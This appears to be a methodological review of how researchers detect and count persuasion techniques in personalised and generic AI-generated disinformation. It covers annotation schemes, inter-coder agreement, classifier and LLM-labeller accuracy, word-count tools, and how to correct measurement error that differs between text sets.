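# Measuring persuasion techniques in AI-generated disinformation: personalised and generic texts compared

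## What is being measured: techniques, tailoring and persuasion

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Misinformation is a wider term that also covers honest mistakes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write disinformation cheaply and in any quantity. They can also write both a generic version of a false story and versions tailored to pensioners, students or one party's voters. Researchers compare these versions by counting the manipulative devices in each, asking people or other models which version seems more convincing and, in some experiments, testing whether readers' beliefs change. In laboratory studies, the researchers usually request the false text themselves and never show it to the public, so "disinformation" there refers to the false claim rather than to a real campaign to spread it.

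*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) traces the word "propaganda" to the seventeenth century, when it referred to spreading the Catholic faith in the New World, and notes that it soon turned pejorative. The paper takes its definition from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American educational body of the 1930s, which defined propaganda as expression of opinion or action "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions of other individuals or groups" with some predetermined end in view. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) uses a textbook definition, under which propaganda is a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour as the propagandist wishes. Neither definition requires the content to be false, so a truthful recruiting poster can meet both.

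*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) follows a standard textbook in treating persuasion as intentional, non-coercive influence through symbols, typically language. A persuasion technique is a recognisable way of wording or arguing that a writer uses to influence a reader, such as emotionally loaded vocabulary or an appeal to fear. Many papers call these propaganda techniques. Advertisers and health ministries use them too, so finding one in a text does not show that the text is false.

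A persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false, but a language model can treat it as a sign of falsehood, as *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers briefed Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, on the persuasion strategies common in fact-checked falsehoods and had it rate the believability of true and false claims from 1 to 7. The briefing alone lowered its ratings of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and did not lower its ratings of false ones. When the researchers added a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not in itself make a claim false, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims widened to 1.96 points, compared with 0.88 with no briefing. For GPT-4o-mini, the other model they tested, the briefing improved the separation of true from false claims even without the reminder.

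### Generic and personalised texts

A personalised text is one that a model was asked to adapt to a described person or group. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of persuasion by language models, calls this practice "personalization" or "microtargeting" and describes it as tailoring a message to the target's demographic or psychological profile. A generic text makes the same claim, but the model was given no description of an audience. Some papers call such texts "target-agnostic".

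*Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024) tests personalised disinformation using six false narratives about health and politics. The researchers describe each narrative to the model with a title that gives the main idea and an abstract that adds some context, and they name a target group. They left out stories tied to events or people outside Europe so that every narrative could plausibly be adapted to every target group.

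Keeping the claim fixed matters because the mix of techniques varies a great deal with the topic. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) applied a classifier (a model trained on labelled examples to label new text) to disinformation on four subjects. The odds of an appeal to fear were 1.9 times as high in COVID-19 disinformation as in the average of the other three subjects. The corresponding ratio for patriotic appeals in disinformation about the Russo-Ukrainian war was about 7. Comparing personalised texts about the war with generic texts about climate change would therefore mostly measure the effect of topic rather than personalisation.

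The persona is the audience description given to the model. It may specify only a country, a generation and a political orientation. Related studies use the word in other ways, which causes confusion. In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) give their models a "persona" that sets the writer's outlook. Guo and colleagues use personas to simulate readers. Their model answers as a particular US adult, based on a profile the researchers built from that person's replies to more than 500 survey questions.

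Personalising a text is different from using persuasion techniques in it. A model can adapt a story to Spanish students by moving it to Salamanca and changing the names, without adding any technique. A generic text can also contain many persuasion techniques.

### Counts, ratings and changed minds

A technique count describes a text, either by the number of distinct techniques it uses or by the total number of times it uses them. A text that uses loaded language nine times and no other technique scores one on the first count and nine on the second, so the result of comparing two texts can depend on which count a study reports.

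Perceived persuasiveness is how persuasive a person, or a language model standing in for one, rates a text, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Attitude change is how much reading the text changes the reader's own belief. To measure it, researchers need either an answer from the same reader beforehand or a control group that did not read the text.

More tailoring does not always bring more persuasion, although people tend to assume that techniques, tailoring and persuasion rise together. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured tailoring and persuasion separately. Twenty-four people each held four short conversations in a virtual-reality headset with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart-rate and pupil measurements and was told to adapt its tone to them. During the first two conversations,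 when participants did not know about the measurements, they rated the adapting chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the other 2.33. After the researchers told them, ratings fell, and the adapting chatbot's advantage shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which may be due to chance.

The analysis found no sign of a similar fall in attitude change after the disclosure. Over the whole session, participants moved an extra 0.57 points toward the chatbot's side when it adapted to them. With only 24 participants, the analysis could have missed a drop. The disclosure also always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or familiarity may explain the lower ratings. Even so, the ratings alone would have suggested that disclosure removed most of the adapting chatbot's persuasive effect, and the attitude data do not support that conclusion. In 44 of the 93 conversations that the researchers could score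 for direction, the participant's opinion did not change.

Connecting a technique to a change of attitude is harder than measuring either, because it requires two texts that differ only in the technique. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* warns that texts which differ purely in persuasiveness are difficult to produce. Removing an appeal to fear from a paragraph, for example, usually also makes it shorter, calmer and less specific.

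### From seven devices to 23 techniques

The habit of listing techniques goes back to November 1937, when the Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1937), in *How to Detect Propaganda*, told readers of its bulletin that they were fooled by propaganda chiefly because they did not recognise it. The essay named seven devices:

- name calling, which gives the opponent a bad label;
- glittering generalities, which attach "virtue words" such as freedom or honour to a programme;
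- transfer, which borrows the prestige of a church, a flag or another revered symbol;
- the testimonial;
- plain folks, in which the speaker poses as an ordinary person;
- card stacking, which covers omission, distortion and false emphasis;
- the band wagon, or "everybody's doing it".

Two of the seven devices are directly relevant to personalised disinformation. The band wagon already included tailoring. According to the essay, the propagandist directs the appeal to groups with common ties and addresses people "as farmers or as school teachers; as housewives or as miners". Card stacking included leaving facts out, and the Institute thought it the hardest device to detect, because readers often lack the information needed to notice it.

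The essay was unsigned. Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, establishes from the Institute's records that its author was Clyde R. Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College. Shortly before, Miller had published a version with six devices, which left out plain folks and called transfer "flag waving". Within a few years an estimated one million American schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach, and pupils at a high school in the Bronx wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices".

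Social scientists liked the list less because its seven categories overlapped, which made them useless for the quantitative content analysis that the political scientist Harold Lasswell was then developing. Researchers were also starting to measure the effects of messages, and Sproule reports that experimenters soon found that familiarity with the devices did not reliably prevent propaganda from changing attitudes. The problem that identifying a technique does not show its effect on readers is therefore nearly as old as the list. *Glittering Generalities* (Bauer, 2024) draws the wider parallel between those interwar studies of propaganda and today's research on disinformation.

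Researchers later used these lists to build software that detects propaganda. Earlier detection systems had labelled whole articles, often by giving each one the label of its outlet. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, had professional annotators read 451 news articles and mark the exact words that carried any of 18 techniques. Existing lists included Miller's seven techniques, a later list of at least 24 and a Wikipedia page with 69. The researchers kept only techniques that appear in journalism and that an annotator can judge from the text alone. They left out card stacking because judging it requires comparing the article with outside sources.

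The annotators found 7,485 instances. Loaded language (2,547) and name calling (1,294) made up just over half of them, while there were only 367 appeals to fear or prejudice, 330 instances of flag-waving and 15 straw men. For SemEval-2020, a competition in which teams test their language software on a common task, Da San Martino and colleagues cut the list to 14 techniques by merging or dropping the rarest. The number of labels therefore depends partly on a theory of persuasion and partly on which techniques annotators can find often enough to train a model on.

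Versions for other competitions followed, including one with 22 techniques for memes in 2021. The most widely used list for news text now comes from SemEval-2023 Task 3 and has 23 techniques in six groups. *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out the definitions and coding rules. More than 30 people applied them to about 1,000 documents in six languages.

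| Group | What marks it | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Goes after a person, group or thing and leaves the topic aside | Name calling; guilt by association; casting doubt; appeal to hypocrisy; questioning the reputation |
| Justification | Supports a statement with an explanation or an appeal | Flag waving; appeal to authority; appeal to popularity; appeal to values; appeal to fear or prejudice |
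| Distraction | Draws the reader away from the main argument | Straw man; red herring; whataboutism |
| Simplification | Reduces causes, consequences or choices too far | Causal oversimplification; false dilemma; consequential oversimplification (the slippery slope) |
| Call | Urges the reader to act or think in some way | Slogans; conversation killer; appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Works through the words and is not an argument in itself | Loaded language; obfuscation; exaggeration or minimisation; repetition |

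Researchers now use the list to generate texts as well as to analyse them. Kao and colleagues had three language models write attacks on 972 press releases from US research and defence agencies. Each model applied each of the 23 techniques to every release twice, once in a long text and once in a social media post, which produced 134,136 texts. *ExTax* (2026), a method for detecting disinformation, still has a language model look for the six groups of techniques. The *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy* for a shared task on Slavic languages extends the list to 25 by adding false equivalence and appeal to pity.

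### Emotion, identity and evidence on the list

Work on personalised disinformation often turns on three broader families, and the 23 techniques cover them unevenly.

Emotional appeal is wording that persuades by arousing a feeling such as fear, anger, pride or warmth. Two of the 23 labels cover most of it. Loaded language refers to single words and phrases with a strong emotional charge, whether hostile or flattering. An appeal to fear is an argument that supports or rejects an idea by frightening the reader about what could happen. The labels are less suited to gentler feelings. For example, a touching anecdote in plain words does not clearly fit any of them.

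Identity framing presents a claim as a matter of who the reader is or which group the reader belongs to. Flag waving is the form of it that appeals to a group's pride or promises the group a benefit, whether the group is a nation, a generation, a political party or any other. An appeal to values supports an idea with something the audience holds dear, such as tradition, religion, fairness or liberty. One would expect a persona to bring out this family of techniques in particular, since the persona supplies the group and suggests its values.

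Researchers choose where to draw the line between the two families. Sahitaj and colleagues sort the 14 techniques of 2020 into three categories of their own and put flag-waving under emotional appeals, along with loaded language, name calling, appeals to fear and slogans. Piskorski and colleagues keep it under justification but note that it can be seen as an appeal to emotion. If one study reports more emotional appeals in personalised texts and another reports more identity framing, both may have found the same kind of sentence and classified it differently.

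Selective evidence means using the facts that favour a conclusion and leaving out those that count against it. It has almost no label of its own. Exaggeration or minimisation and causal oversimplification, which names one cause where there are several, come close, but both depend on words that are present in the text. Guo and colleagues do include groups for hiding and for manipulating information in a separate list of 48 strategies. They derived that list, with the help of a language model, from 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had already examined.

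The families also differ in how often their labels occur. Leite and colleagues report that loaded language accounts for 22% of instances in the SemEval-2023 training data and appeals to fear or prejudice for 5%, while flag waving and appeals to values account for about 2% each. Emotional labels therefore outnumber identity labels by roughly seven to one even before any text is personalised. A count of all occurrences mostly reflects vocabulary, so a text could double its identity framing with little effect on the total. Classifiers trained on such data also have few examples of the techniques that tailoring ought to produce.

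### A marked example

Take an invented and harmless falsehood, that wind chimes make tomatoes sour. A generic sentence might run as follows, with the marked words in italics and each label after them:

> Take down your wind chimes, because their *ghastly jangling* (loaded language) turns tomatoes sour and *could ruin your whole crop* (appeal to fear).

Now suppose the persona is older gardeners in the imaginary village of Eastmere who care about tradition:

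> *We Eastmere growers take pride in our tomatoes* (flag waving), so let us *keep to our grandparents' ways* (appeal to values) and take down the *ghastly* (loaded language) chimes whose *spiteful jangling* (loaded language) turns the fruit sour.

The labels follow the rules of Piskorski and colleagues, who ask annotators to mark the smallest stretch of text that shows the technique and allow marks to overlap. Strictly, the marks for flag waving and the appeal to values should each also include the words about removing the chimes, because annotators include the conclusion that such an appeal supports. Under the guidelines, words about fear, values or nationhood count as a technique only when the text uses them to justify something, so "Eastmere growers" on its own would get no label.

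The generic sentence contains two distinct techniques and the personalised one contains three. If every occurrence is counted, the totals are two and four. Neither total shows that the personalised version dropped the appeal to fear and added two kinds of identity framing. The central falsehood, that jangling sours tomatoes, is not marked in either version, because annotators are not allowed to fact-check or to use outside knowledge to decide whether a technique is present.

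The marks also don't measure whether the sentences change what gardeners believe. A grower in Eastmere might give the second sentence six out of seven for persuasiveness, perhaps because people enjoy reading about their own village, and still believe that wind chimes do tomatoes no harm. To measure a change in belief, a researcher would have to ask growers about the chimes before and after they read the sentence, or compare growers who read it with growers who did not.

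Suppose finally that the personalised version added, "Three gardens with chimes had sour tomatoes last summer," and that this was true, but twenty other gardens with chimes had sweet ones. The added sentence is plain in tone and uses neither fear nor flattery. It may well be the most misleading thing in the text, but an annotator who had only the text would have no reason to suspect it.

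## How coders, classifiers and word counts find techniques

The labels on the two Eastmere sentences follow written rules that a coder has to learn and apply. Coding thousands of generated texts by hand would take too long, so most researchers use software. They may train a classifier on texts that people have already coded, give a general-purpose language model the definitions, or run a program that looks up each word in a list. All of these methods make mistakes, and so do human coders. A comparison of personalised and generic texts can be valid despite many mistakes, as long as they are about equally common in both versions.

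### Coding by hand

Before building their 2019 corpus, Da San Martino and colleagues considered paying members of the public to code it, but in preliminary trials the average person could not set their own views aside. Readers were unlikely to mark a plainly propagandistic text as propaganda if it expressed something they already believed. Personalised texts are written to express what their readers already believe, so coders who belong to the target group may see fewer techniques in them than outsiders would.

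The researchers therefore used professionals, who had definitions of the techniques and a flowchart of questions. The flowchart first separated faulty reasoning from appeals to emotion. Two annotators coded each article independently, then went through all the marks with a third person, the consolidator, to agree on a final version. The 451 articles took 395 hours of work, or a little over 50 minutes each.

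The researchers measured agreement between annotators with gamma, a statistic that compares both where two people placed their marks and which labels they chose. A gamma of 1 means identical annotations, and 0 means agreement no better than random marking. The two pairs of annotators scored only 0.24 and 0.28 before they discussed the articles. After the discussions, gamma between each annotator and the final version ranged from 0.39 to 0.74. Because the annotators helped to write the final version, these higher figures do not show that a second team would have chosen the same labels.

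Most of the disagreement came from passages that only one annotator had marked. When two annotators marked the same words, they usually chose the same label. Of the 11,122 instances that only one annotator had spotted, 5,921 were kept after the discussion. The share kept was 70% for one annotator and 31% for another. A technique count from one coder therefore partly depends on how attentive or suspicious that coder is.

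Short texts are no easier to code. Sahitaj and colleagues asked three people to choose the most important of 14 techniques in each of 355 tweets that earlier coders had identified as propaganda. All three chose the same technique for 7.6% of the tweets. For three broad categories, at least two of the three coders agreed on 88% of tweets, but they would have done so on about 78% by picking at random among equally likely categories. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.21 for the broad categories and 0.12 for the 14 techniques.

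Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for two coders:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders each mark 10 of 100 sentences as flag waving, and five of those are the same sentences, they agree on 90 sentences, the five they both marked and the 85 that neither marked. Two people who each marked 10 sentences at random would agree on 82 on average. The coders have therefore achieved 8 of the 18 points of agreement available beyond chance, a kappa of 0.44. Most techniques are rare, which is when raw agreement most overstates coders' reliability.

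Coders still disagree in more recent datasets. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) describes about 48,000 Arabic and English news passages and social media posts labelled with the 23 techniques. Gamma between the individual coders and the final labels was 0.55 for Arabic and 0.54 for English. In *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) report agreement of 0.63 for a corpus of Indian news labelled with 20 techniques. Their figure measures how far the marked passages overlap, without correcting for chance, and comes from only 46 passages in 20 articles. They deliberately filled that sample with borderline cases, so agreement on ordinary articles may be higher.

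Some techniques are much harder to spot than others. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) had native speakers with annotation experience code parliamentary debates and Telegram posts. The coders had most trouble with whataboutism, red herrings, false equivalence, straw men, oversimplification and deliberate vagueness. To recognise a straw man, a coder has to remember what the opponent actually argued, perhaps several paragraphs earlier. Recognising vagueness means noticing that something is missing, whereas an insult can be recognised from the words themselves. Human coding probably undercounts techniques that depend on the course of an argument, and a classifier trained on the results will learn to do the same.

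### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers test an automatic method on texts that people have coded but that the method has not seen. Suppose 20 out of 100 sentences contain flag waving. A classifier flags 24 sentences, and 12 of those really contain it. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 12 out of 24, or 50%. Its recall, the share of true cases that it finds, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

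F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here it comes to 0.55. Papers report F1 either on a scale from 0 to 1 or out of 100.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the lower of the two, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by flagging everything. On the 2019 corpus, a program that called every sentence propaganda had perfect recall, a precision of 24% and an F1 of 39 out of 100. However, two classifiers with the same F1 can produce very different technique counts for the same text, because one flags too much and the other too little.

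Scoring is more complicated when the software also has to find the exact words. Da San Martino and colleagues give partial credit, character by character. If a coder marks "ghastly jangling" as loaded language and the classifier marks only "jangling", all 8 characters the classifier marked are correct, so precision is 100%, but it found only 8 of the coder's 16, so recall is 50%. A mark with the wrong label gets no credit, even if it covers exactly the right words.

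### Classifiers trained on coded text

Fine-tuning starts with a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text. Researchers add a final layer that produces a score for each technique, run thousands of coded passages through the model and adjust its internal numbers to bring the scores closer to the coders' labels. On a new passage, the classifier assigns every technique that scores above a threshold the researchers choose. Lowering the threshold catches more of the true cases but usually produces more false alarms.

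In 2019, Da San Martino and colleagues used BERT, a language model from Google, to find passages that use persuasion techniques and name the technique in each. Their best version had an F1 of 0.39 for finding the passages, and 0.23 for finding them and also naming the technique. In the SemEval-2020 competition, these were separate tasks. The best team at finding passages reached an F1 of 0.52, and the best at naming techniques reached 0.62.

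The second figure, 0.62, comes from a test in which the organisers supplied passages that people had already marked. Each passage counted as having one label, so the figure means that the system named the technique correctly in 62% of them. New texts have no such marks, so the software must also find the passages, and it cannot name the technique in any passage it misses.

Scores also varied widely between techniques. According to Da San Martino and colleagues, the winning system scored 77 out of 100 for loaded language and 74 for name calling, but 45 for appeals to fear and 23 for causal oversimplification. It scored 8 for a category that combined bandwagon appeals with comparisons to hated groups. The second-placed system, whose overall score was nearly the same, scored a fairly high 66 for flag waving. This is encouraging for the study of identity framing, although these scores too are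 for passages that people had marked in advance.

#### A classifier for nine languages

Studies of personalised disinformation often cover several countries, so they need a classifier that works in several languages. In *Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning*, Razuvayevskaya, Wu and colleagues (2023) built one by fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on the news paragraphs from SemEval-2023. The training data contained 10,927 paragraphs with at least one technique and nearly as many with none. The classifier can assign any number of the 23 techniques to a paragraph, including none.

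Across nine languages, the fully fine-tuned version had a macro-F1 of 23.7 and a micro-F1 of 41.8 out of 100. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each technique, so a technique with ten cases counts as much as one with a thousand. Micro-F1 is a single F1 calculated from the total correct labels, false alarms and misses for all techniques, so common techniques affect it most.

Macro-F1 and micro-F1 can differ widely. Suppose a test set has 100 cases of loaded language and 4 red herrings. The classifier finds 60 of the loaded phrases and raises 40 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.60. It finds none of the red herrings and raises one false alarm, which gives an F1 of 0. The macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, 0.30. The micro-F1 is 0.59, because it pools the counts and the few red herrings barely change the totals.

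The real data are about this lopsided. The most frequent technique in the training set has 44 times as many examples as the rarest. After loaded language, the most common techniques are doubt and name calling, which appear in 15.6% and 12.8% of the training paragraphs, while appeals to time and whataboutism each appear in 0.5%. A macro-F1 of 24 beside a micro-F1 of 42 therefore means that the classifier is moderately good at a few common techniques and poor at many of the others. The micro-F1 roughly describes the accuracy of a study that adds up all its labels, but the macro-F1 matters much more if the study reports each technique separately or counts the distinct techniques in a text.

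The six training languages were English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. The test set added Spanish, Greek and Georgian, for which the classifier had no coded examples. Neither set included Portuguese or Hindi, both of which appear in AI-TRAITS, a large collection of generated disinformation. The classifier's accuracy in Portuguese is unknown, but researchers could measure it using coded Portuguese news from a later competition, which Piskorski and colleagues mention in their account of the Slavic corpus.

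Accuracy varies widely even among the nine languages. The average micro-F1 was 44.9 for the training languages and 35.7 for the other three. Italian had the highest score, 55.1, and Greek the lowest, 26.7. English scored only 34.9, below Georgian at 42.6, although it had more training paragraphs than any other language. If a study found more techniques in Italian texts for Italian personas than in Greek texts for Greek personas, the difference could come from the classifier. Comparing personalised and generic versions within one language is safer.

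The organisers of SemEval-2023 kept the correct answers for the test set private to stop teams from fitting their systems to it. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues could therefore get overall scores for all nine languages, but could examine individual errors only in the six for which they had other coded data. They note that the organisers published no figures for agreement between the coders. A low score could therefore result from a weak classifier, inconsistent labels or both.

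The classifier is already in use outside research. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists and fact-checkers that includes it. The tool highlights sentences, names the techniques and has a slider for changing the confidence threshold. The slider suits a journalist who is going to read the article anyway. In a research paper, the results can depend on the threshold, so readers need to know which one the researchers used and whether they fixed it before they saw the results. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues set theirs at 30%, well below the 50% they used for another task, because earlier experiments had shown that the threshold greatly affected accuracy.

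### Language models as labellers

An LLM judge needs no coded training set. The researcher writes a prompt that defines the techniques, perhaps with an example of each, and asks the model to list the techniques in a text. Sahitaj and colleagues broke the job into steps for Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The model copied out the suspicious passages, briefly explained each one, chose a technique for each, and then chose one for the whole tweet. The prompt contained a definition and an invented example for every technique.

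The researchers also checked whether the model's answers were stable. Five identical runs gave identical labels. When they shuffled the order of the definitions and examples for every tweet, 81% of the labels on passages and 94% of the labels on whole tweets stayed the same in all five runs. These rates are far higher than those at which human coders agreed, but a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. The model found no technique in 94 tweets. The researchers read these tweets and judged that 30 contained rather clear propaganda, which was hard to recognise without knowing the background.

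In a second study, people received the model's passages and labels before choosing a technique for the whole tweet. They agreed with one another more often and worked faster. The model may have drawn attention to passages that people would otherwise have missed, and missed passages were the main cause of disagreement in 2019. Several people may also have accepted the same suggestion. Because either could explain the higher agreement, it is weaker evidence of quality than agreement between people who worked alone.

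Studies that test prompted and fine-tuned models on the same texts provide the most direct evidence about accuracy. The table gives their F1 scores out of 100. For prompted models, it shows each study's best score from a model given no worked examples.

| Study | Task | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kmainasi and colleagues | Does an English text contain any technique? | 73.5 | 68.3 |
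| Kmainasi and colleagues | Does an Arabic text contain any technique? | 76.3 | 67.2 |
| Afroz and colleagues | Find and name techniques in the SemEval-2020 news articles | 23.5 | 18.7 |
| Afroz and colleagues | Find and name techniques in Indian news | 41.2 | 29.4 |

Fine-tuned models scored higher in every case. The high scores were for the easy question of whether a text contains any technique at all, on which a coin toss would already score 47 in English and 50 in Arabic. Kmainasi and colleagues found that scores generally fell as they asked for more detail, from yes or no to the six groups, then the 23 techniques, then the exact words. Comparing personalised and generic texts usually requires the detailed answers.

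Larger models did not do better at the yes-or-no question. GPT-5 scored 65.7 in English and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 68.3. In Arabic, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the coin toss. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have stronger successors, so these figures are not an upper limit. Still, the order of the models suggests that general ability is not the main problem. Coders decide what counts as loaded language partly by conventions they settle among themselves. A model learns those conventions when it is fine-tuned on the coders' labels, but a short definition in a prompt conveys only some of them.

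Better prompts can close part of the gap. Afroz and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning about the cues for each technique, kept only the reasoning that brought the model's marks closer to the coders', and reused it as examples over 25 rounds. This raised the score on Indian news to 36.4. On the SemEval-2020 articles their method reached 20.0, and another automatic method for improving prompts reached 23.3, almost level with the fine-tuned model. These methods avoid training the model but still need texts that people have coded, which limits the labour they save.

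Prompted models can also flag too much. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) reports an F1 of 63.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, slightly above the SemEval-2020 record, though the tasks differ. The model found 78% of the true cases (recall), but only 54% of its labels were correct (precision). Scores for the same technique also varied widely between models. For loaded language, a Claude Sonnet model scored 0.89 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.49. Most models had trouble with clichés, bandwagon appeals and false dilemmas. The scores for single techniques average the F1 for "present" with the F1 for "absent", so a model that never detected a rare technique could still get nearly 0.5.

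LLM judges may handle unfamiliar material better than the trained classifiers, which learned mainly from news written by people. A model's imitation of a Facebook post for young voters is a different sort of text. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuned BERT models did poorly on data from new sources while prompted language models still did well. The paper itself uses four prompted models to judge about 65,000 texts by people and machines, but only on whether each text is persuasive, so it does not show which method best identifies individual techniques in generated text.

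A possible compromise is to have a large model label texts and then train a small model on those labels, as Sahitaj and colleagues did. Kmainasi and colleagues tried a version of this with GPT-5 as the large model and found that it did not work as well as training on human labels. The small model can also reproduce the large model's errors.

### Word lists

The oldest automatic instruments count words. The best known is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program by the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues. It looks up each word of a text in a dictionary and adds one to the count for every category the word belongs to. The categories include anxiety, anger, positive emotion and pronouns such as "we" and "our". Some dictionary entries are word stems, which cover several forms of a word. The program then reports each category's count as a percentage of all the words in the text.

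First-person plural pronouns make up 4 of the 29 words (about 14%) in the personalised Eastmere sentence ("we", "us" and "our" twice), while the generic sentence has none. The difference may well reflect identity framing, but a pronoun count alone doesn't show that a text uses that technique.

Moral-foundations dictionaries work in the same way. They are based on a theory, associated with the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, that people's moral judgements draw on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The original dictionary lists words for respecting and violating each concern. The later extended Moral Foundations Dictionary gives each word a probability for every concern, based on passages that readers highlighted. These dictionaries are attractive for research on personalisation because they cover values, for which the coded news corpora have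 few examples.

Word lists have practical advantages. Anyone can inspect them, they give the same result every time, and they need no coded examples. Their weaknesses come from counting each word without regard to the sentence around it:

- Negation. "Nobody need fear wind chimes" adds to the count for fear, although the sentence is reassuring.
- Quotation. "My neighbour called the chimes a deadly menace, and the council found them harmless" contains alarming words that the writer reports and then rejects.
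- Irony. "A triumph, another bucket of sour tomatoes" looks cheerful to a program that counts positive words.
- Context. "Our village is holding its fair on Sunday" has a group word in it, and perhaps a word for justice as well, but justifies nothing.

Context is a particular problem when comparing personalised and generic texts. If a persona describes loyal churchgoers who respect tradition, a text that merely greets them in those terms will score higher on loyalty, sanctity and authority, because the program has picked up the persona's wording from the prompt. The coding rules require a separate judgement of whether the text also uses the group's values as a reason to believe the false claim.

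A word list also can't detect a straw man or a red herring, because these depend on how one statement relates to another. Piskorski and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their Slavic corpus that used only sequences of three to five characters, which is close to judging a passage by its vocabulary. It had some success with loaded language, name calling, flag waving and appeals to values, and much less with techniques of distraction and simplification. Its macro-F1 was 0.19 in Bulgarian, 0.18 in Polish and 0.04 in Russian, even though the researchers had marked which passages contained a technique. Vocabulary thus carries some information about identity framing, but not enough to identify it reliably.

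Researchers can also use a word list together with other features. One team in SemEval-2020 combined LIWC categories with features from a modern language model and came thirteenth in the task of naming techniques.

### Equal rates, unequal errors

Fine-tuned classifiers use context, but they can learn shortcuts that resemble a word list. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, found that their detector labelled phrases such as "our community" as flag waving wherever they occurred, and sometimes labelled a quoted insult as name calling. Personalised texts are likely to contain many phrases like "our community", so the classifier may raise more false alarms in them than in generic texts, which can create an apparent difference where none exists.

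Suppose that 20% of sentences contain flag waving in both a set of 1,000 sentences from generic texts and a set of 1,000 from personalised texts, and that the classifier finds 60% of these cases in each set. Only the false alarm rate differs. The classifier wrongly labels 5% of the other sentences as flag waving in the generic texts and 15% in the personalised texts.

| | Generic | Personalised |
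|---|---|---|
| Sentences with flag waving | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 120 |
| Total flagged | 160 | 240 |
| Measured rate | 16% | 24% |
| Precision | 75% | 50% |

The measured rate is 50% higher in the personalised texts only because the classifier's errors differ between the two sets. Even with a million sentences, the measured rates would be 16% for generic texts and 24% for personalised ones, and the difference would be highly statistically significant.

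An accuracy check on the two sets combined would also fail to reveal that the classifier gives the wrong answer to the study's question. The classifier flags 400 sentences in total, 240 of them correctly, and 400 sentences actually contain flag waving. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.60, which is respectable in this field. The total count is exactly right, because the 160 false alarms and 160 misses cancel out.

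To correct the error, people need to code a random sample from each version separately. Suppose they code 300 sentences from each and find 60 with flag waving in both samples. In the generic sample, the classifier had flagged 36 of those 60 and 12 of the other 240, which gives a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the personalised sample, it had flagged 36 of the 60 and 36 of the other 240, so the false-alarm rate is 15%. The researchers can now work backwards from the measured rate:

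true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the generic texts, this is (16 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5), or 20%. For the personalised texts, it is (24 − 15) ÷ (60 − 15), also 20%, so the apparent increase disappears. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Researchers must sample texts from each version and calculate the error rates separately. If they pooled the samples, they would find an average false-alarm rate of 10%. Using that rate for both versions gives (16 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10), or 12%, for the generic texts and (24 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10), or 28%, for the personalised ones. The correction would widen the false difference between the versions, with the personalised rate going from 50% higher than the generic rate to more than double it. Borrowing error rates from a published test on news articles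 carries a similar risk.

The same samples allow another calculation that avoids dividing by a small and uncertain number. In the personalised sample, half of the flagged sentences contain flag waving, as do about 10.5% of the unflagged ones. Across all the personalised texts, the classifier flags 24% of sentences and leaves 76% unflagged. The estimated share of sentences with flag waving is 0.24 × 50% plus 0.76 × 10.5%, which again comes to 20%.

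In this example, most of the information comes from the human coders. Even without a classifier, the 300 sentences they coded from each version would give a fair estimate of the difference, with a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points. Adding the classifier's labels for all the other sentences reduces the margin to about 5.5 points. The real margins would be wider because sentences from the same text tend to resemble one another. A more accurate classifier would reduce them further, but one with an F1 of 0.60 saves much less hand coding than one might expect from its speed.

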